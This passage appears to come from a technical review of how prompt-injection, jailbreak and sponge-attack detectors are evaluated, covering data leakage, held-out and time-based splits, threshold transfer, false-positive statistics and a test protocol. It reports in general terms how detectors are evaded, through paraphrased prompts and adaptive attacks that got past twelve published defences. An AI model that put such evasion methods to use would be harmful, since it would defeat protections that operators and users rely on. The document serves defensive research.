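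The same texts appear with and without wrappers, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could measure the wrappers' effect directly. The following figures are for CASCADE without the language-model review, with referred inputs counted as flagged.

| Input | Flagged without wrapper | Flagged with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Benign texts (747 pairs) | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Attacks (2,493 pairs) | 86.0% | 98.0% |

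The wrappers made both kinds of input easier to classify. CASCADE's F1 is 0.95 on the full test but 0.85 on the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, where its recall is 85.8% and its FPR is 21.1%. About a third of the drop comes from the lower share of attacks (56% instead of 70%), and the rest comes from the higher error rates.

The test set also contains, word for word, 73% of the reference texts that CASCADE uses for its similarity search. Removing the affected inputs mainly made the test easier, because nine in ten of them had no wrapper. The slight rise in F1 that followed, from 94.8% to 95.5%, therefore does not show that the overlap is harmless. Among attacks without wrappers, recall was 92.4% for those in the reference set and 83.2% for the rest. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the overlap may not account for the whole gap.

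The surviving accounts of how the developers chose CASCADE's thresholds disagree, but they all involve the same 5,000 inputs or a subset. Even the results without wrappers therefore do not come from a test on unseen data.

### How to count a referral

F1 requires every input to be either flagged or passed, but CASCADE can also refer an input to a person. CASCADE looks accurate if referrals count as flagged, but if only blocked inputs do, the version without the review model catches almost nothing.

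| Version | What counts as flagged | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without review model | Referred or blocked | 94.8% | 11.7% | 0.95 |
| Without review model | Blocked only | 0.8% | 1.5% | 0.02 |
| With review model | Referred or blocked | 94.8% | 11.7% | 0.95 |
| With review model | Blocked only | 42.3% | 4.7% | 0.59 |

The version without the review model blocks 51 inputs and refers 3,424, or 68.5% of the total. If an operator's traffic resembled this test set, people would have to review more than two-thirds of it. Few operators could afford that many reviewers, and the F1 of 0.95 does not reflect this workload.

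The review model turns 1,492 referrals into blocks, which cuts the share of inputs that need a human check to 38.6%. If referrals count as flagged, F1 does not change, because these inputs were already counted as flagged.

Even the low FPR for blocked inputs, 1.5% in the version without the review model, is weak evidence of how well the detector judges inputs. All 23 benign blocks came from a component designed to check a model's outputs. The test contained no outputs, so CASCADE misapplied this component by running it on the first 100 characters of each input.

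Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing the number of inputs with each outcome next to the confusion matrix, so that an operator can apply the counting rule that fits how the system will run. They also examined six other defences for MCP and found that each team used its own test data and its own way of counting decisions, so the published figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

### Retraining on generated attacks

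Authors also use generated attacks to improve a detector, and must then decide what to test it on. Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, found that rephrasing prompts without changing their meaning lowered an existing detector's accuracy from 95.91% to 65.26%. They rephrased benign prompts as well as attacks so that a retrained detector could not identify attacks by signs of rephrasing. Accuracy counts errors on both attacks and benign prompts, so the drop may include false alarms as well as missed attacks.

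After retraining, accuracy on a separate set of prompts rose from 82.12% to 94.14%. Chen and colleagues had set these prompts aside before generating any data, which prevents direct copying between training and test. However, the test attacks were in their original wording and came from the same collection as those used to generate the training data.

The result shows that retraining helped with ordinary attacks from that collection, but not how much of the 30-point loss on rephrased prompts the detector recovered or how well it would handle prompts from another generator. Answering those questions would require testing the detector on attacks from a different collection, rephrased by a different model, and reporting recall and the FPR separately.

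### When generated attacks are useful

Generated attacks can cover kinds of attack that public collections lack. CASCADE's test set, for example, has only one "tool shadowing" attack, too few for a useful estimate of recall in that category, but a generator could supply hundreds. New attacks can also reveal weaknesses that established ones do not. PromptArmor missed 3.7% of the attacks at the easy level of PromptSleuth-Bench, which resembles earlier benchmarks, and 35% at the hard level.

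Researchers who generate attacks can also control what changes from one input to the next. Attacks collected from the internet differ in topic, length, language and source at once, which makes it hard to explain why a detector misses some of them. CASCADE's inputs could be compared with and without wrappers only because somebody had constructed both versions from the same text.

The labels are usually known too, since whoever inserts an injection into a document knows where it is. Labels in public datasets are often unreliable, as Wang and colleagues complained. But the label on a generated attack records what its author intended. If rephrasing accidentally removes the harmful request, the input is benign, and a detector that correctly lets it pass is scored as having missed an attack.

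The main objection is that a large set of generated attacks can create false confidence. Suppose a detector's recall is 99% on attacks from one generator, 90% on those from a second and 40% on those from a third. With 10,000 attacks from the first generator, researchers can measure the 99% to within about 0.2 percentage points. They still learn nothing about recall on attacks from the other two generators, and testing 10,000 more from the first would not help.

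A second generator helps if it is independent of the first. It should use a different model and different templates, and preferably be written by people who did not build the detector. The researchers should also keep its attacks out of training and tuning, and report recall separately for each generator. The prompt-shield documents did not meet all these conditions, but they revealed a failure that the first synthetic test had missed.

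External test sets add attacks the defence's authors neither wrote nor selected. If some labels look doubtful, researchers can recheck a sample and publish the results along with the error rate they found. Dropping the set leaves readers with only the benchmarks the authors preferred.

People should also check the labels of generated attacks, using a random sample of all inputs and without seeing the detector's verdicts. Checking only the detector's apparent errors gives a biased result. Suppose a test has 1,000 supposed attacks, of which 50 are actually harmless, and the detector flags 45 of those 50. A reviewer who looks only at the missed attacks would find the other five and never see the 45. If the detector also flags 50 of 1,000 correctly labelled benign inputs, its false positive rate appears to be 5% but is about 9% (95 of 1,050).

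Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of the inputs that CASCADE had flagged despite their benign labels and found that one was a request for malicious software. This confirms that the test contains wrong labels, but a sample of eight flagged inputs cannot show how many there are, or how many of the detector's apparently correct decisions match a wrong label.

They also recommend a check that requires no new data, in which a simple classifier uses only traces of how the test was made, such as the wrapper or template. If this classifier scores far above the baseline of flagging every input, a high score for the real detector may come from the same traces. For CASCADE, 70% of the inputs are attacks, so the baseline F1 is already 0.82 and the wrapper rule's 0.84 is only slightly higher. The rule's 100% precision reveals the problem, so this check needs precision and recall as well as F1.

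## How to test a detector on unseen attacks

A test prompt that is absent from a detector's training data may still come from the same template, generator or dataset as hundreds of the training examples. Researchers who claim results on unseen attacks therefore need to say whether they held out individual prompts, templates, generators or whole datasets, because a good score supports a different claim in each case.

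| Unit left out | What test and training attacks may still share | What high recall supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | Template, generator, dataset | The detector recognises more attacks from the same collection |
| Template, a fixed text with a slot for the request | Generator, dataset | It does not depend on that fixed wording |
| Generator, the program or model that writes the attacks | Method | It does not depend on one generator's phrasing |
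| Dataset | Attack family, sometimes copied texts | It works on another collection of known attacks |
| Attack family | Semantic or non-semantic kind | It catches a new method that resembles known ones |
| All semantic or all non-semantic attacks | Aim, such as wasting computation | It catches a kind of attack it had no examples of |
| Everything published after a date | Any attack still in circulation | It would have coped with the attacks that followed |

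These units overlap. A new dataset may consist entirely of old attack families, and attacks collected this month may include prompts that people have copied for years. The choice of unit matters, since Fomin's probe detected far fewer harmful requests when he left out both datasets of such requests than when he left out one.

### Splits by time

A split by date comes closest to real use, because a deployed detector faces attacks written after its training. Malware researchers had already worked out rules for such splits. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, 10% of them malicious.

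| Split | F1, DREBIN | F1, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random, ten folds | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

A random split usually puts at least one member of every malware family in the training data, and one variant can be enough for a classifier to recognise the others. In the third row, the classifier can tell the two periods apart by features such as newer Android functions, without learning much about malware.

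Pendlebury and colleagues derive three rules. Every training example must be older than every test example. The malicious and benign examples in each test period must both come from that period. The share of malicious examples in the test must match the real share. Researchers who report recall and the false positive rate separately don't need the last rule.

Breaking the third rule can hide the effect of time. When 90% of the apps in both training and test data were malicious, DREBIN's F1 fell only from 0.98 with the random split to 0.94 with the split by date, but flagging every app as malicious would score 0.95 on the same test.

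To summarise how a classifier ages, Pendlebury and colleagues compute F1 for each month and take the area under the resulting curve, which they call AUT (area under time). For N months with scores F(1) to F(N),

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ [F(k) + F(k + 1)]/2, with k running from 1 to N − 1.

Over 24 months, AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning classifier. But DREBIN did better than the deep-learning classifier in the first few months, so an operator who retrains often might prefer it. The extended study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

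In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) took 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023 and split them by date. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

That is a much milder decline than in the malware study, and the way Piet and colleagues built the dataset may partly explain it. Many of the jailbreaks come from a website where users voted on them. For each day, the researchers drew jailbreaks at random in proportion to their votes, so a popular one can recur for months with different harmful requests. The 5.5% miss rate is an average over old and new jailbreaks, so the rate on new ones alone could be considerably higher. Splitting by date also doesn't prevent a detector from learning to tell the sources apart, because the benign prompts come from a different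 source than the attacks throughout the period.

### Fixed test sets from new sources

Most public attack collections have no reliable dates, so researchers more often set aside whole datasets. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* uses three fixed test sets. The researchers trained detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of mostly harmful requests, and deepset, a collection of injections. They chose each detector's threshold to maximize macro F1 on 149 validation prompts from the same pool, then kept it for every test. No data from the new sources influenced the features, models or thresholds.

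The table gives macro F1, averaged over three versions of each detector trained on different random splits of the pool.

| Detector | Familiar sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Embedding classifier | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

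The two fine-tuned language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, score highest on familiar sources but lowest on Qualifire. The simplest detector scores highest of the four when the benign inputs are NotInject's hard negatives. The researchers suspect that the attacks in that set contain a few words that strongly indicate an attack.

All three tests hold out datasets from training, but none holds out an entire attack family. HarmBench contains harmful requests, as do two of the three training datasets. DeBERTa's macro F1 still fell from 0.93 to 0.75, so a new dataset from a familiar attack family was enough to cause a large drop.

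The study also reports recall at an FPR of 1%, where DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks from familiar sources, 34% from HarmBench, 35% of the injections tested alongside NotInject and 10% from Qualifire. For these figures, the researchers chose a threshold from the scores on each test set instead of using the frozen one, so an operator could only have found it in hindsight. The test on familiar sources has only 40 benign prompts, so a single false alarm already gives an FPR of 2.5%.

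Results for one detector can also vary widely between training runs. On the NotInject set, DeBERTa's recall at a 5% FPR averaged 60% over the three versions, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so a study that trained it only once could have reported a recall far from that average.

### Carrying one threshold to other inputs

An operator has to choose a threshold before new attacks arrive. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tests this situation with three released detectors and a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, used as a judge. Biswas chose each threshold so that it flagged 1% of 399 benign prompts from deepset, then applied it unchanged to four other datasets.

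In two of those sets, BIPIA's injections appear inside emails and tables. The "harmful" injections add scams or misinformation, while the "hijack" injections change the form or language of the model's answer without adding harmful content. The table gives recall in percent.

| Detector | Direct injections (deepset) | Jailbreaks | Harmful indirect | Hijack indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 45.2 | 86.4 | 35.0 | 30.7 |
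| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 46.8 | 99.0 | 78.3 | 30.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 16.3 | 91.7 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen judge | 68.8 | 91.9 | 53.3 | 19.5 |

The false-positive rates, also in percent, come from the same thresholds.

| Detector | deepset | Jailbreak dataset | BIPIA documents | NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 19.2 |
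| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 1.0 | 19.6 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen judge | 1.0 | 8.8 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The larger Prompt Guard caught 78.3% of the harmful indirect injections, but it also flagged 14.5% of the benign documents. When Biswas reset the detector's threshold to flag 1% of those documents, recall fell to 31.7%. Recall on new attacks therefore means little without the false positive rate on benign inputs of the same form.

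The two tables together also show whether a detector needs a better threshold or ranks attacks poorly. On hijack injections, the judge had an AUROC of 0.909, so it ranked attacks well, but its threshold was too strict for documents. ProtectAI v2 had an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than chance, and it caught only 0.7% of these attacks even with a threshold suited to the documents.

This panel tests whether a threshold transfers, which is not quite the same as testing unseen attacks, because Biswas neither trained the detectors nor removed anything from their training data. All of the detectors did well on jailbreaks, which Biswas considers close to what they were built to catch. Yet when Biswas trained a classifier to tell deepset's attacks from those in each of the other sets, it was almost perfect every time, including on jailbreaks. How different the attacks look is therefore a poor predictor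 of whether a detector will miss them.

Building the indirect part took three failed attempts, each of which would have given a misleading result:

- In the first, Biswas scored injected instructions on their own, although in practice they arrive inside a document.
- The second used a detector that Biswas had trained on direct injections, and it flagged nearly every document, harmful or not.
- The third counted BIPIA's harmless task requests as attacks, so a detector that correctly passed them appeared to fail.

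Biswas then ran the remaining injections on two small language models. About 41% succeeded on one and 43% on the other. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard, the attacks each detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught, so the misses were not mainly weak attacks.

Biswas gives a median length of 19 tokens for the documents with injections, which raises a doubt about the data because it is about the same as for standalone prompts and surprisingly short for an email or a table. All the documents come from BIPIA, so documents from another source could give different results.

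#### Confidence in a wrong answer

Some applications treat a detector's score as a probability, which is sound only if the detector is calibrated. Calibration error is usually measured by grouping inputs by score and averaging the gaps between each group's mean score and its actual fraction of attacks, weighted by group size.

For the larger Prompt Guard on harmful indirect injections, this error was 0.062 across all inputs. Biswas recalculated it for the attacks alone, taking 1 as their correct score, and got 0.907. The error across all inputs is low because the test had 60 attacks and 778 benign documents. Attacks were only 7.2% of the inputs, so even scoring all of them at zero would add only 0.072 to the overall error.

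The contrast does not prove that the scores are miscalibrated in the ordinary sense. A detector that gave all 838 inputs a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on this test, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. The error on attacks alone mostly shows how low the detector scores them. That is still useful, because an error of 0.907 means that the attacks had a mean score of 0.093. At most 19% of them can have scored 0.5 or more, so an operator who used a threshold of 0.5 would miss at least 81%.

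Biswas also measures severity, the mean of 1 − s over the missed attacks, where s is the detector's score. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and test set with enough misses to estimate it. Low thresholds explain much of this for the three released detectors. Their thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, and a missed attack must score below the threshold, so severity could not have been lower than 0.972. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the missed attacks scored about 0.001 to 0.007 on average, well below most of the thresholds. A system that sends only inputs with middling scores to a human reviewer would therefore let these attacks pass.

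### One threshold for sixteen datasets

Goehausen and Sousa test Gate, their own company's detector, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. They use a single threshold for all the datasets, which avoids a common source of inflated scores: picking the best threshold for each one. They choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a pooled FPR of at most 1%.

| Threshold | F1, pooled | Recall | FPR | Mean F1 over datasets |
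|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR limited to 1% | 0.974 | 95.4% | 1.0% | 0.957 |
| Highest F1, no limit | 0.987 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 0.984 |

The threshold without a limit has the higher F1 because about 73% of the prompts are attacks. This share follows from the published F1 of 0.844 for flagging every prompt. If only 1% of the prompts were attacks, the same detection and false positive rates would give an F1 of 0.65 for the limited threshold and 0.32 for the one without a limit.

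Both rows come from ordinary cross-validation, so they are not results on unseen datasets. The FPR of 1.0% is not an independent finding either. Goehausen and Sousa describe searching for the operating point on the same held-out predictions they then scored, although another passage says the threshold came from separate validation data.

Scores on individual datasets vary widely at this threshold. F1 is 0.987 on SafeGuard, 0.802 on BIPIA and 0.746 on ILION-Bench, a set with a role-playing structure. When Goehausen and Sousa left ILION-Bench out of training, its F1 was also far below the average for left-out datasets. They write that this average bounds the loss on a new kind of data, but F1 on a single dataset can fall below the average, as it did on ILION-Bench.

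They run about ten diagnostic checks with every evaluation. Some would be worth copying:

- Threshold transfer: they find the threshold that gives the target FPR on each source separately and measure how far these thresholds spread.
- Length bias: they correlate the score with the length of the input and treat a correlation above 0.3 in either direction as a warning.
- Training gap: they compare F1 on the training rows with F1 on the held-out rows to detect overfitting.
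- Paraphrase: they check how much the last stage of the detector depends on exact wording.

Another check, adversarial validation, can mislead anyone testing a detector on unseen attacks. It trains a second classifier to distinguish training rows from test rows, and counts an AUROC near 0.5 as a pass. Any random split of one pool should pass. If the test attacks differ from the training data, the AUROC should be high, as it was in Biswas's comparison of attack sets.

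Goehausen and Sousa also describe the thresholds from their five folds as tightly clustered, but the thresholds range from 0.20 to 0.65. F1 varies only from 0.985 to 0.987 across the folds, so it gives little guidance on where to put the threshold.

### A protocol

The designs above each control part of the problem. A fuller test would combine them in the following order.

1. Name the unit to leave out and the claim that the test should support.
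2. Search for near-duplicates across all sources and delete from the building data anything that closely matches a test input.
3. Keep the held-out family out of everything that shapes the detector, including its training data, its database of known attacks, the wording and examples in a judge's prompt, the choice of model and the threshold.
4. Fix one operating point before the test.
5. Run the test once and report recall for each family and the FPR for each benign source, with the number of inputs behind each rate.

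For the second step, Goehausen and Sousa cut each text into overlapping pieces of five characters and group two texts if they share at least about 80% of all the pieces found in either. This is fast enough for large collections, but they note that it misses heavy paraphrases and translations, so it is sensible to compare embeddings too.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. The team has to rebuild the detector from the start for each attack family it leaves out. Removing a family from the training data is not enough if the team still uses it to pick the best of ten prompts for a judge. Deleting the family's stored examples from a finished detector is not enough either, because the prompt and threshold would still reflect them.

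Setting the threshold by a target FPR instead of F1 simplifies the fourth step, because it requires only benign inputs. Some of the benign inputs in the test should come from sources not used for calibration. Otherwise the test cannot show the kind of increase in FPR that Biswas found, from 1% on deepset to 46% on NotInject for the same detector.

Jia and colleagues argue that a defence must be effective against attacks and preserve the usefulness of the application, which for a detector means a low FPR. This is why the last step reports both rates. On one of their benchmarks, PromptGuard caught every attack and had an AUROC of 0.92, but it flagged 89% of the clean texts. That benchmark has 4,900 attacked texts and 700 clean ones, so PromptGuard's F1 would be 0.94, barely above the 0.93 it would get by flagging every text. On a second benchmark, a detector called Attention Tracker had an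 AUROC of 1.00 and no false alarms, but missed 69% of the attacks at its threshold.

### A worked design for sponge attacks

Suppose a team has built a detector of sponge attacks that first searches a database of known attacks and then uses a judge. The team has 500 prompts from each of four attack families, of which A and B are semantic and C and D are non-semantic. The four families in the SHIELD study would not be enough here because only AutoDoS is fully semantic, so leaving out all semantic attacks would be the same as leaving out AutoDoS.

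The team sets aside 200 prompts from each family for testing and can use the other 300 to build the detector. It then builds the detector six times:

- once with all four families;
- four times with one family left out;
- once with both semantic families left out.

The build without A uses no prompts from A to fill the database, choose the judge's instruction or set the similarity threshold. Each build's threshold is set to give an FPR of 1% on a benign calibration set. All six builds are tested on the same benign inputs, which come from several sources. One source should consist of honest requests for long answers, which are the hard negatives for this kind of attack.

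The results might look like this.

| Family | Recall, all families included | Recall, this family left out | Recall, A and B left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, semantic | 98% | 88% | 35% |
| B, semantic | 97% | 84% | 30% |
| C, non-semantic | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| D, non-semantic | 99% | 70% | 99% |

The column with all families included in training shows only that the detector catches new prompts from generators it was trained on. Recall on A drops modestly when the team leaves A out, because B still provides examples of fluent sponge attacks. When the team leaves out B as well, recall on A falls to 35%. The team could claim that the detector generalises from one fluent family to another, but not that it detects fluent sponge attacks without training on any.

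Including family C when building a detector does not help it much with family D. The two families apparently have little in common except that neither reads as language, so the labels "semantic" and "non-semantic" can be misleading.

On a balanced test with an FPR of 1%, the F1 for family A would be 0.98, 0.93 and 0.51 in the three columns. The detector design and the 200 test prompts are the same in all three. The team should still report the FPR separately for each build, since leaving out attacks can change which benign inputs the detector flags.

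### Defences that update themselves

When a defence learns from attacks, its recall on a new attack family changes with each update. Recall at first encounter measures how much protection users have before anyone knows about the attack, and recall after each update shows how quickly the defence learns.

Suppose the team leaves one family of attacks out when building the defence, then sends it 1,000 prompts from that family in five batches of 200. The team records recall on each batch before allowing an update. If recall is 30%, 75%, 88%, 92% and 95%, the average is 76%, far above recall on the first batch and well below recall on the last. In deployment, the 140 attacks missed in the first batch would have reached the operator's system.

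Each batch must contain new prompts, because a defence that stores missed attacks would detect the old ones. The team should also check each new batch for near-copies of stored prompts. Even then, all five batches come from one generator, so the last figure supports claims only about that generator.

After each update, the team needs to remeasure the FPR on every benign source and recall on the older attack families. A detector that learns to recognise sponge attacks disguised as requests for long reports may start to block genuine requests for them.

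Piet and colleagues show why a detector needs a separate score on attacks it hasn't seen before. They retrained their jailbreak detector every week on its own labels instead of new human ones. This cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and worked as well as retraining on human labels for all the earlier data. But self-training works only when attacks change gradually. If the detector labels a completely new attack benign, it will train on that wrong label and may become more confident in its mistake.

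They therefore add a second system that tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a language model answer questions known to be harmful. At an FPR of 1%, this system missed 4.1% of attacks, compared with 0.2% for the weekly retraining. But it found some attacks unlike anything in the training data, including GCG attacks. A comparison based only on average recall would favour the retraining and overlook the second system's purpose, which is to catch new kinds of attack.

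### How many inputs and how many families

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n benign inputs. If its true FPR is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign inputs with no false alarms. This figure comes from a one-sided upper bound of about 3/n, where n is the number of benign inputs. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, which raises the upper end to about 3.7/n.

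The team needs more inputs if the detector raises false alarms. With one false alarm, the one-sided bound is about 4.7/n, so the team needs about 4,700 inputs. With two, it needs about 6,300. A detector can also fail the test by chance, since one with a true FPR of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,000 inputs. The team would need about 20,000 inputs to have roughly an 80% chance of showing that this detector's FPR is below 0.1%.

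These calculations assume that the inputs are independent and drawn from traffic like the operator's. Three thousand benign prompts made from ten templates provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

When estimating recall on unseen attacks, the number of attack families usually matters more than the number of prompts. In the worked design, recall on the four left-out families averaged 84.5% (88%, 84%, 96% and 70%). Treating the 800 test prompts as the only source of uncertainty gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 87%, but that interval applies only to new prompts from the same four generators.

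To estimate how the mean might change with other families, the team should resample whole families, drawing four at random with replacement, so that one may appear twice and another not at all, and computing the mean. Repeating this many times gives a 95% interval of about 75% to 93%, several times wider than the first. Even this interval is too narrow with so few families. An interval based on the t distribution, which accounts for the small number of families, runs from about 67% to 100%.

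The bootstrap intervals in the Gate and Biswas studies come from resampling individual prompts. Goehausen and Sousa resample within each dataset, so their intervals do not show how much the result would change with other datasets. Biswas's 150 hijack injections come from only five categories, and adding a sixth could move recall well outside the published interval.

The formula for false alarms also applies to attack families. If a detector does well on all four left-out families, the 95% upper bound on the fraction of families it would fail on is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. Lowering the bound to 10% would take good results on 29 families. The bound also assumes that the tested families are a random sample of future ones, but researchers test families that have already been published. With only four families, the individual recalls are more useful to an operator than any interval around their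 mean.

### Limits of tests with held-out attacks

Even if a team leaves an attack family out of a detector's training, the underlying language model may already have been trained on it. Goehausen and Sousa think public injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of modern base models. Attacks newer than the base model's training data avoid this problem, but only if the team also keeps them out of the later steps in building the detector.

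The larger limitation of a held-out test is that nobody designed its attacks to evade the detector being tested. Real attackers can observe what a detector blocks and change their attacks to get past it. Nasr and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, so recall on a fixed set of attacks is an upper bound on recall against an attacker who adapts.

Jia and colleagues tested Attention Tracker against adaptive attacks. On a benchmark where it had missed no ordinary attacks, it missed between 66% and 96% of adaptive ones, depending on how much of the attack they allowed to change. The adaptive tests used only 50 cases from that benchmark, but the gap is too large to be chance. Jia and colleagues ask developers to make a best-effort attempt to attack their own defences before claiming that these work. The result depends on the skill and time put into the attempt,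 so a paper reporting the result should describe that effort along with the recall.
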